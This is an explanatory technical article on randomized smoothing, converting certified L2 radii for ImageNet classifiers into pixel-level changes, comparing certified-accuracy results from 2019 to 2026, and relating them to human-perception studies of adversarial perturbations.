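# How certified L2 radii compare with visible and real-world image changes

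## What a certified L2 radius is and how large it gets on ImageNet

Randomized smoothing is a method for building image classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. It comes from research on adversarial perturbations. Given a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually compute a pattern, too faint for a person to see, that makes the network mislabel the photograph when added to it. Many early defences were shown only to withstand known attacks, and other researchers often then found attacks that worked. A certified defence gives a certified radius for each image, with a proof that no perturbation smaller than this radius can change the prediction.

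ImageNet is the standard large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 classes. Classifiers usually take its images as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The L2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker changes one pixel value from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1. If the attacker changes every pixel value by 0.01, the L∞ norm is 0.01 but the L2 norm is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives certificates in the L2 norm.

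### From noisy copies to a radius

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the certificate that later work builds on. It applies to a smoothed classifier, which is built from an ordinary network called the base classifier. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The certificate does not cover the base classifier itself, which may be as fragile as any other network.

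Let p be a lower bound, greater than one half, on the probability that the base classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy. Then the smoothed classifier returns that same label for x + δ whenever the L2 norm of δ is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 because 97.7% of a bell curve lies below the point two standard deviations above its mean. The full theorem also has a term for the runner-up label: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top label and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of every other label. Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the short formula. This reduces the radius only slightly because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the noisy copies that don't get the top label tend to get the same other label.

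The proof works by looking for the worst possible base classifier. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that anyone knows about the base classifier is that it gives the top label to at least a share p of the original cloud. How badly could it do on the shifted one? The worst arrangement turns out to be a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with every wrong answer on the side towards which the cloud moves. With that boundary, the top label's share of the shifted cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of δ. This stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), and any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well. Nothing about the network's architecture or training enters the argument, which is why the method scales to networks that other proof techniques of 2019 could not handle. (Lecuyer and colleagues, and then Li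 and colleagues, had earlier proved certificates of the same kind with smaller radii.)

Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label. They then classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, count how many receive that label, and use the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard exact interval for proportions, to turn the count into a lower confidence bound p. They set the error rate α to 0.001, so for each image the chance that the stated radius is too large is at most one in a thousand.

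Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "hummingbird". The raw share is 0.99. The lower confidence bound is a little less, about 0.989, and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29. Multiplying by σ gives a radius of roughly 1.145. The same arithmetic for other counts gives:

| Copies with the top label, out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Radius R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
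| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

A comfortable majority therefore certifies only a small radius. A radius of even twice the noise level (1 here) requires the base classifier to give the same answer on nearly 98% of heavily corrupted copies.

### The sampling ceiling

In the last row the base classifier gave one label to every copy, and R still stops at 1.91. The reason is statistical. A run of 100,000 unanimous answers cannot rule out a true probability slightly below 1. The best available lower bound after n unanimous answers is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that the procedure can ever return is

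R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the ceiling on the certified radius is about 3.81σ, which is roughly 0.95, 1.9 and 3.8 for noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This ceiling applies even when the base classifier returns the same label for every input and the true radius is infinite.

Drawing more samples raises the maximum radius only slightly. A million samples would raise it to about 4.35σ, while 10,000, a number later papers often use to save computation, lower it to about 3.2σ. Cohen and colleagues estimated that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but the formula gives a figure closer to 220,000. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took them 110 seconds. In practice, getting a larger radius requires a larger σ, which means the base classifier has to recognise objects through more noise.

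The theorem also describes the exact smoothed classifier, whereas the program someone would run estimates its output from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. For everyday predictions the program might draw only 100 copies, which took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside R can push the vote towards an even split, forcing abstentions at a high rate. The user then gets no answer, even though the certificate remains true because the exact smoothed classifier still returns the right label.

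### Which pixel scale the radius refers to

Readers need to know the pixel scale to interpret an L2 radius, and three scales are in use. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 on the [0, 1] scale has a norm of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 255. The third scale comes from a routine preprocessing step that subtracts the mean of each colour channel over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation. For ImageNet these deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so the same perturbation has a norm of about 4.4 after that step.

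"Normalized pixel space" could mean either the [0, 1] scale or the standardized one, and radii on the two scales differ by a factor of more than four. Cohen and colleagues use the [0, 1] scale in their ImageNet tables. They wanted radii in original image coordinates, so they added noise before standardizing the image and made standardization the first layer of the base classifier. They also write their radius of 0.5 as 127/255, which fits only the [0, 1] scale. Later ImageNet tables use the same certification procedure, noise levels and grid of radii, and appear to use the same scale.

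Not all radii are on the [0, 1] scale, though. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with older certified networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, they used the same preprocessing as those networks, which in one comparison meant dividing by 0.225. They warn that some of the resulting radii are not comparable with others in the same paper. A radius is on the [0, 1] scale if the noise is added before standardization.

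### Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3. Each figure is for the noise level that gave the highest accuracy at that radius. They trained the base classifier, a ResNet-50 (a mid-sized network at the time), on noisy images. They tested on 500 images, every hundredth one in the validation set, so the sampling error is about plus or minus two percentage points.

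The summary table at the front of the paper contains a misprint. It pairs the 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.50 and 57% accuracy on unaltered images, but the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.50 is 1.91. The full results in the appendix give 0% at radius 2 for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00, so the accuracy on unaltered images that goes with the 19% is 44%, not 57%.

In the full results, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.50 to 1.00 lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 67% to 57% to 44% but increases the largest radius that can be certified. Higher image resolution eases this trade-off in one respect. If an image's width and height double, a classifier can first average each 2 × 2 block of pixels and so tolerate noise with twice the standard deviation, because averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation. This doubles the certified radius. But the image also has four times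 as many pixel values, so the change allowed per pixel value, when spread evenly, stays the same.

Most of the progress since then has come from better base classifiers. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues introduced a method in which a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and a strong ordinary classifier then labels the result. The proof still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as one.

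*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) built on this to avoid using one σ for all images. One smoothed network picks the noise level σ for each image, here 0.5 or 1.0, and a second classifies the image at that level. The 2019 theorem assumes σ is the same everywhere, so it does not directly cover this method. Sun and colleagues prove that σ only needs to be constant within the certified region. They certify the choice of σ out to one radius and the label out to another, then report the smaller radius. They split the permitted error of 0.001 between the two steps.

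The table compares their ImageNet results with those from 2019. All rows after the first three are from Sun and colleagues' report, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Multiscale is an earlier variable-noise method by Jeong and Shin (2024). A dash means no figure was reported.

| Method and noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
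| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | – |
| Multiscale, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% | – |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

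Certified accuracy has risen since 2019 by about 15 percentage points at radii 0.5 and 1, and by about 6 at radii 1.5 and 2. The older denoising method, with σ chosen to suit the radius, beats the newer dual method at every radius from 0.5 to 2. Sun and colleagues report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% for the dual method at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but these are relative improvements over Multiscale. Their method does let a single classifier certify some images at all of these radii. Its accuracy is between 1 and 4.5 points lower than that of the denoising method at σ = 0.5 for radii 0.5 to 1.5, but it reaches 17% at radius 2, where the denoising method with that fixed σ certifies no images.

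Using fewer noisy copies makes the large radii on the right-hand side of the table harder to certify. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, an image gets a radius of 1.5 only if at most three copies receive a different label. With 100,000 copies, about 100 can differ, which is more than three times the rate. The 34.8% at radius 1.5 would therefore probably rise with more sampling. A radius of 3 at σ = 1.0 requires the same near-unanimity, and the 12% from 2019 is still the only figure in this comparison for that radius. The table covers only a few of the methods in use, so it is not a list of records for 2025 and 2026.

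In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extend the denoising idea by steering a diffusion model towards the input image over many steps. They track how much each step draws on the image, which keeps the certificate valid. Their ImageNet results cover only radius 0, on 250 images. The version that takes a majority of five votes reaches 60.4% accuracy at σ = 1.0 and 32.0% at σ = 2.0, against 62.0% and 26.8% for the method of Carlini and colleagues. The gain at σ = 2.0 suggests a benefit under very heavy noise, but accuracies at radius 0 are not enough to place the method in the table. Shpilevskiy and colleagues write that smoothing "can only certify against small attacks".

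### The Laplace-bridged method and the missing error term

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0, which look competitive at first sight. Their method takes 10.8 seconds per image instead of more than 120 and uses a network trained without noise. They state that it preserves the formal guarantee, but whether it does depends on where the probability p comes from.

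In standard smoothing, p is a lower bound on how often the base classifier gives the top label to real noisy copies of the image. Instead of making those copies, Lin and colleagues run the network once, approximate its internal features near the image by a linear function, and derive an approximate Gaussian distribution for the output scores. They then replace the Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities and is easy to sample from. They draw 100,000 samples from it, count how often the top label wins, compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, and use it as p in R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

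The confidence bound in the last step covers only the randomness of drawing from the Dirichlet distribution. The radius makes no allowance for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove a bound for the step from the Gaussian to the Dirichlet distribution, but it holds only when the spread of the scores is small, and it includes a constant whose value they do not specify. They give no bound for the linear step, which they justify on the grounds that the noise is small. However, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on 150,528 pixel values has an L2 norm of about 194.

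At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires p to be at least 0.977, so even if the approximation gives a probability of 1, an error of 2.5 percentage points would invalidate the certificate. The actual errors may be larger than that. Lin and colleagues also applied standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 to ImageNet networks trained without noise, and found a certified accuracy of 0.4% at radius 0. This means direct sampling could prove a majority for the correct label on almost no images. Their own method, also without noise in training, reaches 67.0% at radius 0. Unless the two results come from very different networks, the approximate p is far from the real one for most images.

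The 2019 theorem does not cover the classifier implied by the Dirichlet distribution either. It requires a smoothed classifier that averages one fixed function over noise that shifts with the image, and the Dirichlet approximation changes with the image in ways that do not reduce to such an average. Given the algorithm and theorem as stated, the 58.2% and 46.5% are therefore estimates of robustness and should not be ranked with certified accuracies. They are also lower than the denoising method's 64.4% and 52.4% at the same radii. Subtracting a proven bound on the total approximation error from p before computing R would repair the argument.

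### Beyond the radius

The certificate does not cover perturbations larger than R, and Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the noise votes alone. For any perturbation with a norm above R, there is a base classifier (the flat-boundary classifier from the proof) that has exactly the same vote probabilities on noisy copies of x but whose smoothed version gets the perturbed image wrong. The theorem is tight in this sense, and certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network.

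The actual smoothed classifier may still return the same label just outside R. It is certain to change its label there only in special cases, such as a linear classifier with two classes. Cohen and colleagues construct an example at the other extreme, where the input is a single number instead of an image. The base classifier returns label B inside a narrow band around zero and label A everywhere else. They choose the band's width so that noise centred on zero lands outside it only slightly more than half the time. The certified radius at zero is then tiny, and they can make it as small as they like. But noise centred anywhere else lands in the band less often, so the smoothed classifier returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite.

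Cohen and colleagues tested where real networks fall between these extremes. They took an ImageNet smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25, kept the images that it labelled correctly and with a certificate, and searched for a perturbation that changed the label. They used projected gradient descent with 20 steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's average error over 1,000 noisy copies, and held the total perturbation within a set limit. The search succeeded on 17% of the images with a limit of 1.5R and on 53% with a limit of 2R.

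For at least 53% of those images, the nearest image with a different label is between R and 2R away, so the certificate understates the true radius by less than a factor of two. For the other 47%, the test does not show whether the true radius is below 2R. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack maximised a stand-in for the attacker's real goal, and they did not try to build the strongest possible attack. A stronger one could only raise the success rates.

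## What a radius of 0.5 to 3 allows in an image: the calculation

A certified radius limits the L2 norm of a change, wherever in the image the change falls. If m pixel values each change by the same amount c, the norm is c√m, so a radius R allows each value to change by up to R/√m. The conversions below all use this formula and give changes in levels. One level is 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

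| Radius R | Change to every pixel value | Change along a line one pixel wide across the image | Single pixel values taken from 0 to 255 | Black pixels turned white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 levels | 4.9 levels | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.66 levels | 9.8 levels | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.31 levels | 19.7 levels | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.97 levels | 29.5 levels | 9 | 3 |

Each column uses the whole radius on one kind of change. Some counts in the last two columns give a norm of exactly R, but the theorem covers only norms strictly below R. At R = 3, for example, the third white pixel would have to be slightly darker than pure white.

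### The change spread over the whole image

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 pixel values, and √d is about 388. Dividing the radius by 388 and multiplying by 255 gives the RMS change in levels, which is 0.33 at R = 0.5 and 1.97 at R = 3. A uniform brightness shift has the same limits because it adds the same amount to every pixel value. Brightening a photograph by one level has a norm of 1.52, and brightening it by two has a norm of 3.04, which is just outside a radius of 3.

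A radius of 0.5 is only slightly larger than the rounding error in an ordinary image file. When a program resizes a photograph and saves it as an 8-bit file, it rounds every pixel value to the nearest level. The rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between minus half a level and plus half a level, so their RMS size is 1/√12, or 0.29 levels. Over the whole image, that gives an L2 norm of about 0.44.

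The smoothed classifier probably keeps its label under much larger brightness shifts than the certificate proves, since the photographs it learned from vary in brightness by far more than two levels. But the certified radius has to hold in every direction an attacker could push the image, including the worst one, so it is no larger in harmless directions.

### The same budget on a few pixels

Turning one black pixel white changes its three colour values from 0 to 1, which has an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. Radii of 0.5 and 1 are too small for this, though R = 1 allows a black pixel to become grey level 147 out of 255. Turning a mid-grey pixel white changes each value by half as much, with a norm of 0.87, so R = 3 allows twelve mid-grey pixels to turn white, compared with three black ones.

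To give a sense of scale for their ImageNet results, Cohen and colleagues write that a perturbation of radius 1 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. These figures are correct if "pixel" means a single pixel value, such as the red channel at one position. If all three channels change equally, as when a grey spot gets lighter, the figures fall by a factor of √3, to 147, 47, 15 and 4.7 levels. Spreading the same perturbation evenly over all 150,528 pixel values changes each by 0.66 levels, as shown in the table.

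Shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels also leaves its L2 norm unchanged, although it may turn a smooth gradient into speckle. At R = 3, a single certificate covers a haze of just under two levels over the whole photograph, three white dots on a dark wall, and a thin line across the image that is 29 levels brighter than its surroundings. The haze is very likely invisible, but the dots and the line are visible to anyone who looks closely. So no L2 radius corresponds to a fixed degree of visibility, and a perturbation of norm 1 can be imperceptible when spread out as a haze but visible when concentrated in a dot.

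### The largest L∞ change inside the radius

Much of the research on adversarial perturbations uses the L∞ norm instead, and lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to some ε. The two threat models are easy to compare. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the L2 norm is at most ε√d, and it reaches that maximum when every value changes by exactly ε. An L2 certificate therefore covers all L∞ perturbations up to

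ε = R/√d

and no further. This is the same number as the RMS limit, because the L∞ perturbations with the largest L2 norm are the ones spread perfectly evenly.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports that the L∞ perturbation sizes (ε) that have received the most attention are 8/255 and 16/255. The next table gives the L2 radius needed to certify each ε on ImageNet and on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest noise level σ at which the ImageNet radius could be certified with 100,000 noisy copies, which allow a radius of at most 3.81σ.

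| L∞ limit ε | L2 radius needed, ImageNet | L2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | Lowest possible σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 3.04 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.87 | 1.60 |
| 8/255 | 12.17 | 1.74 | 3.19 |
| 16/255 | 24.34 | 3.48 | 6.39 |

A radius of R = 3 covers an ε of just under 2/255. Covering an ε of 8/255 would require the base classifier to give the same label to essentially every noisy copy of the image when the noise has a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white.

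An ImageNet input is seven times as wide and as high as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε requires seven times the L2 radius. On CIFAR-10, Blum and colleagues used L2 radii to certify 62.6% of test images at ε = 2/255, the highest certified accuracy among the seven methods they compared. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 78.8%. On ImageNet, the same ε requires a radius slightly above 3, where the 2019 classifier had a certified accuracy of about 12%. Part of the difference in certified accuracy comes from ImageNet having 1,000 classes instead of ten.

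The containment does not hold in reverse, because the L2 certificate at R = 3 covers a single white dot and an L∞ certificate at 2/255 would not.

### Why a different kind of noise does not remove the √d

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, and Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that other distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020 several groups proved, each under different assumptions, that changing the noise mostly cannot avoid the division by √d for L∞.

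Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent for each pixel value, with the same symmetric distribution everywhere, and that the certificate uses only the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two most common labels. Their proof imagines a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and picks its label according to whether the sum is below or above a threshold. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every pixel value by ε moves the sum by εd, with no cancelling at all. The attacker can therefore shift the sum by one standard deviation with an ε of only σ/√d, which on ImageNet is σ/388. The shape of the noise hardly matters, since a sum of so many independent terms is close to Gaussian whatever the terms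 look like. The resulting bound for L∞ is

ε ≤ σ/(2√2·√d) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂)

Take σ = 1, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01 on ImageNet. Gaussian smoothing certifies an L∞ radius of 1.5/255, and under the bound no noise of this kind can certify more than 4.6/255. Another distribution might in principle triple the radius at the same label probabilities, but it could not remove the √d factor. Kumar and colleagues also prove a second bound for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. By this bound, Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best possible when p₁ is very close to 1. When they retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with differently shaped noise, p₁ depended on the variance and hardly at all on the shape, which suggests that changing the shape at the same variance would not make the noise much easier for the base classifier.

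The same argument gives results for the norms between L2 and L∞. The Lp norm adds up the p-th powers of the changes and takes the p-th root. For p above 2, the largest certifiable radius is proportional to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). The exponent is zero at p = 2, which is why the Gaussian L2 certificate does not depend on d, and it rises to one half at L∞. A poor choice of noise can make the radius much smaller. Kumar and colleagues show that for noise drawn uniformly from a fixed interval, even the L2 radius is below 2√3σ/√d. At σ = 1 on ImageNet, this limit is 0.009 however confident the base classifier is, compared with 3.8 for Gaussian noise with the usual sampling.

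Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence and allow any noise distribution that gives the guarantee for every base classifier. Such a distribution must be hard to tell apart from a copy of itself shifted by any perturbation the attacker is allowed. The L∞ perturbations of size ε include at least d/2 perpendicular shifts, each with an L2 norm close to ε√d, and the noise must be wide in all of those directions at once. They conclude that the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of pixel values. In their view, computing an L2 radius and dividing it by √d is therefore an almost optimal way to certify L∞ robustness by smoothing.

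"Almost optimal" refers to how the noise grows with d, and the constants are loose. Suppose a certificate must cover 8/255 on ImageNet whenever the top label gets 75% of the votes and the runner-up 25%. The theorem of Blum and colleagues requires a typical noise level of only about 0.6. The bound of Kumar and colleagues, which holds only for independent noise, requires at least 8.6, and Gaussian smoothing needs 18. At this image size, the more general theorem does not rule out a much better distribution with noise correlated between pixels, but it shows that any such advantage would disappear as images grew.

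*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general of these results. It proves that a method that uses only label probabilities under random noise cannot reach nontrivial certified accuracy at L∞ radii beyond the order of 1/√d when d is large. Yang and colleagues consider the result of Blum and colleagues indirect, since needing large noise does not by itself limit certified accuracy. Their theorem also covers noise that varies from one input to the next, which Kumar and colleagues had recommended at the end of their paper as the way forward. If Yang and colleagues are right, changing the noise to suit each image does not help unless the certificate also uses something beyond the label probabilities.

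Two ways around this limit remain. One is to collect more information about the base classifier than how often it predicts each label. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists a later method of this type, double sampling randomized smoothing, as a possible solution, but remarks that few researchers had worked on the problem. The other is to reduce the dimension. Blum and colleagues suggest compressing the image first, by principal component analysis or with an autoencoder (a network trained to encode an image in fewer numbers and rebuild it), but leave this for future work. The simplest compression is to average blocks of pixels. If a base classifier could reach R = 3 on images averaged down to 56 × 56, where √d is 97, the certificate would cover an ε of 7.9/255, but R = 3 is hard to reach on such small images.

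Some later work extends the problem to the L2 norm, which seems to be a mistake for Gaussian noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which is unrelated to the method of Sun and colleagues despite its title, quotes a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2021) for noise that is symmetric about the origin. The theorem limits the L2 radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise about equal to the top label's probability. The 2024 paper concludes that the L2 radius shrinks as d grows. But nearly all Gaussian noise lies at a distance of about σ√d from the origin, so the ball's radius must also be about σ√d, and the two factors of √d cancel. This leaves a limit of about 5σ at any image size, which is looser than the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ.

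### Higher resolution and more noise

Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger image tolerates more noise. They were answering the objection that certifying a given L2 radius might seem "less impressive" for a 224 × 224 image than for a 56 × 56 one, because the larger image has sixteen times as many pixel values over which to spread the change. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at both sizes with the same noise, σ = 0.5, and the bird is easy to make out in the large version but hard in the small one. This is the idea behind their block-averaging argument, in which an image of twice the width and height gets twice the certified radius.

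Suppose a smoothed classifier for 56 × 56 images uses σ = 0.5 and certifies a photograph at R = 1. We enlarge the photograph to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 × 4 block, and we build a new base classifier that averages each block before applying the old one. Averaging sixteen independent noise values divides their standard deviation by four, so the new classifier can use σ = 2 and still pass the same noisy small images to the old one. The votes don't change, and the certified radius rises from 1 to 4.

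Brightening the photograph by five levels has a norm of 1.9 at 56 × 56 and 7.6 at 224 × 224, which is also a fourfold increase. The certified radius therefore falls short by a factor of 1.9 at both sizes, R = 1 and R = 4 respectively, and in both cases it allows an even change of 2.6 levels. The same holds for any visible change that is enlarged with the photograph, since each altered pixel becomes sixteen and the norm grows by √16. It also holds for small dots when they are measured by area. An attacker can turn five black pixels white at R = 4 and not even one at R = 1, but each pixel in the larger version has a sixteenth of the area.

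The attainable radius therefore grows exactly as fast as the norm of a fixed visible change, provided that the noise level grows too. The reply by Cohen and colleagues correctly defends smoothing against the charge that higher resolution makes it worse, but it gives no reason to think that a radius of 4 on a large image is better than a radius of 1 on a small one. If σ stays at 0.5 while the image grows, the radius can be at most 1.9, which allows a change of at most 1.3 levels in every pixel, about half of what the small image allowed.

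Experiments on resized images are consistent with this. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against L∞ radius were much the same at all three sizes. Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8, keeping σ at 0.12. The larger versions had larger certified radii, by enough to outweigh the division by √d even for norms above L2. However, the larger versions contained real detail that shrinking had destroyed, whereas enlarging an image adds none.

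Kumar and colleagues call this setting "an artificial scenario". People use high-resolution datasets for tasks that low-resolution images cannot support, so the extra pixels help to tell similar classes apart and are not simply redundant copies for averaging out noise. When Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the median L2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the L∞ radius was smaller by nearly the full factor of seven. The comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution, because ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes and because σ was kept fixed instead of being scaled with image width, as Cohen and colleagues had proposed. Yet a fixed σ matches how researchers use the method. Cohen and colleagues themselves ran both datasets at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, whereas scaling with image width would turn a σ of 0.25 on CIFAR-10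 into 1.75 on ImageNet.

At σ = 2, the noise level in the worked example, the method of Shpilevskiy and colleagues was only about half as accurate on ImageNet as at σ = 1, even at radius 0.

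## What people notice: experiments with human observers

Converting a radius into levels gives the size of a change, but only experiments can show whether people would notice it. Some experimenters show people a photograph and an altered copy and ask whether the two differ. Others show only the altered copy and ask what object is in it. People begin to notice attacks on ImageNet photographs at L2 norms of a few units, but the clearest demonstration that an attack can change which object people see used a much larger norm of 30.

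### Noticing a difference

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the perceptibility of seven kinds of attack, meaning the share of image pairs that observers report as different. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and recruited observers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Observers saw a photograph and an attacked copy in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds in between. They then answered "same" or "different". Other pairs contained two identical images, and observers called 4.1% of these different.

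The researchers tested each attack at three sizes and report about 1,000 answers for each attack at each size. But their total of 14,000 answers, from five people judging each of 2,800 pairs, implies closer to 670. With either number, the lower percentages in the table have a margin of error of about two points.

| Attack | What the attacker may change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
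| L∞ | Each pixel value, by up to 2, 4 or 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | Anything, up to a norm of 2.35, 4.71 or 9.41 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | The image's frequency components | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | The positions of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | The colours, by a common rule | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | Anything within an LPIPS limit | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA | Anything within the same LPIPS limit | 14% | 27% | 45% |

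The original L2 limits are 600, 1,200 and 2,400 for pixel values from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts them to the [0, 1] scale. Laidlaw and colleagues invented the last two attacks, which limit the change by LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations.

The false alarms matter when few pairs are judged different. Suppose observers who see no difference still answer "different" 4.1% of the time. If a share p of pairs gets that answer, observers really saw a difference in a share (p − 0.041)/(1 − 0.041) of pairs. The next table applies this correction to the results for the L2 attack and adds the certified radii.

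| L2 norm | Called different | After correction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | Estimate |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | Estimate |
| 2.35 | 8% | 4% | Measured |
| 3 | 9% | 5% | Interpolated |
| 4.71 | 12% | 8% | Measured |
| 9.41 | 51% | 49% | Measured |

The figure for a norm of 3 is linearly interpolated between the two nearest measurements. The figures for 0.5 and 1 are linearly interpolated between the smallest measurement and the false-alarm rate at a norm of zero. These two are probably too high, because a norm of 0.5 is barely larger than the rounding error in an 8-bit file.

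At a norm of 3, then, observers would miss about 19 out of 20 attacks of this kind. The radii usually reported on ImageNet all fall in the range where people mostly miss spread-out perturbations, although a white dot of the same norm can be easy to see. This supports the usual description of these certificates as protection against changes people would not notice.

However, many unnoticed attacks are larger than the certified radius. Observers missed about 92% of the attacks at a norm of 4.71 and half of those at 9.41, which is about three times the largest radius usually reported. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, the attacks at 4.71 also reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 41.0% for a network trained on attacked images with their correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. A smoothed classifier might be more or less accurate under these attacks, but a certificate with R = 3 does not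 cover them.

The L∞ results are relevant to the popular limit of 8/255. To cover this limit on ImageNet, an L2 certificate would need a radius of 12.17. Observers called 39% of the L∞ attacks different, or 36% after correction. Most of the perturbations within such a certificate would therefore go unnoticed, but people would notice many of them.

### How far the observer study carries over

Nobody controlled the observers' screens. A small, dim or distant display hides faint changes, so a careful laboratory test would probably find lower thresholds. The 250-millisecond blank between the images also makes changes harder to detect. Without it, the changed areas would flicker and draw the eye. Observers with unlimited time and both images side by side would presumably notice more as well.

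The observers also seem to have said "different" only when they were fairly sure, since they called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. If they had been asked to pick the altered image out of two, some of the pairs they called the same might have been above their threshold.

In ordinary use, though, people see only the attacked image, without the original to compare it with. They have to notice that something looks odd, which is harder than spotting a difference from a picture seen a moment earlier. The study therefore probably overstates how often people would notice an attack in practice.

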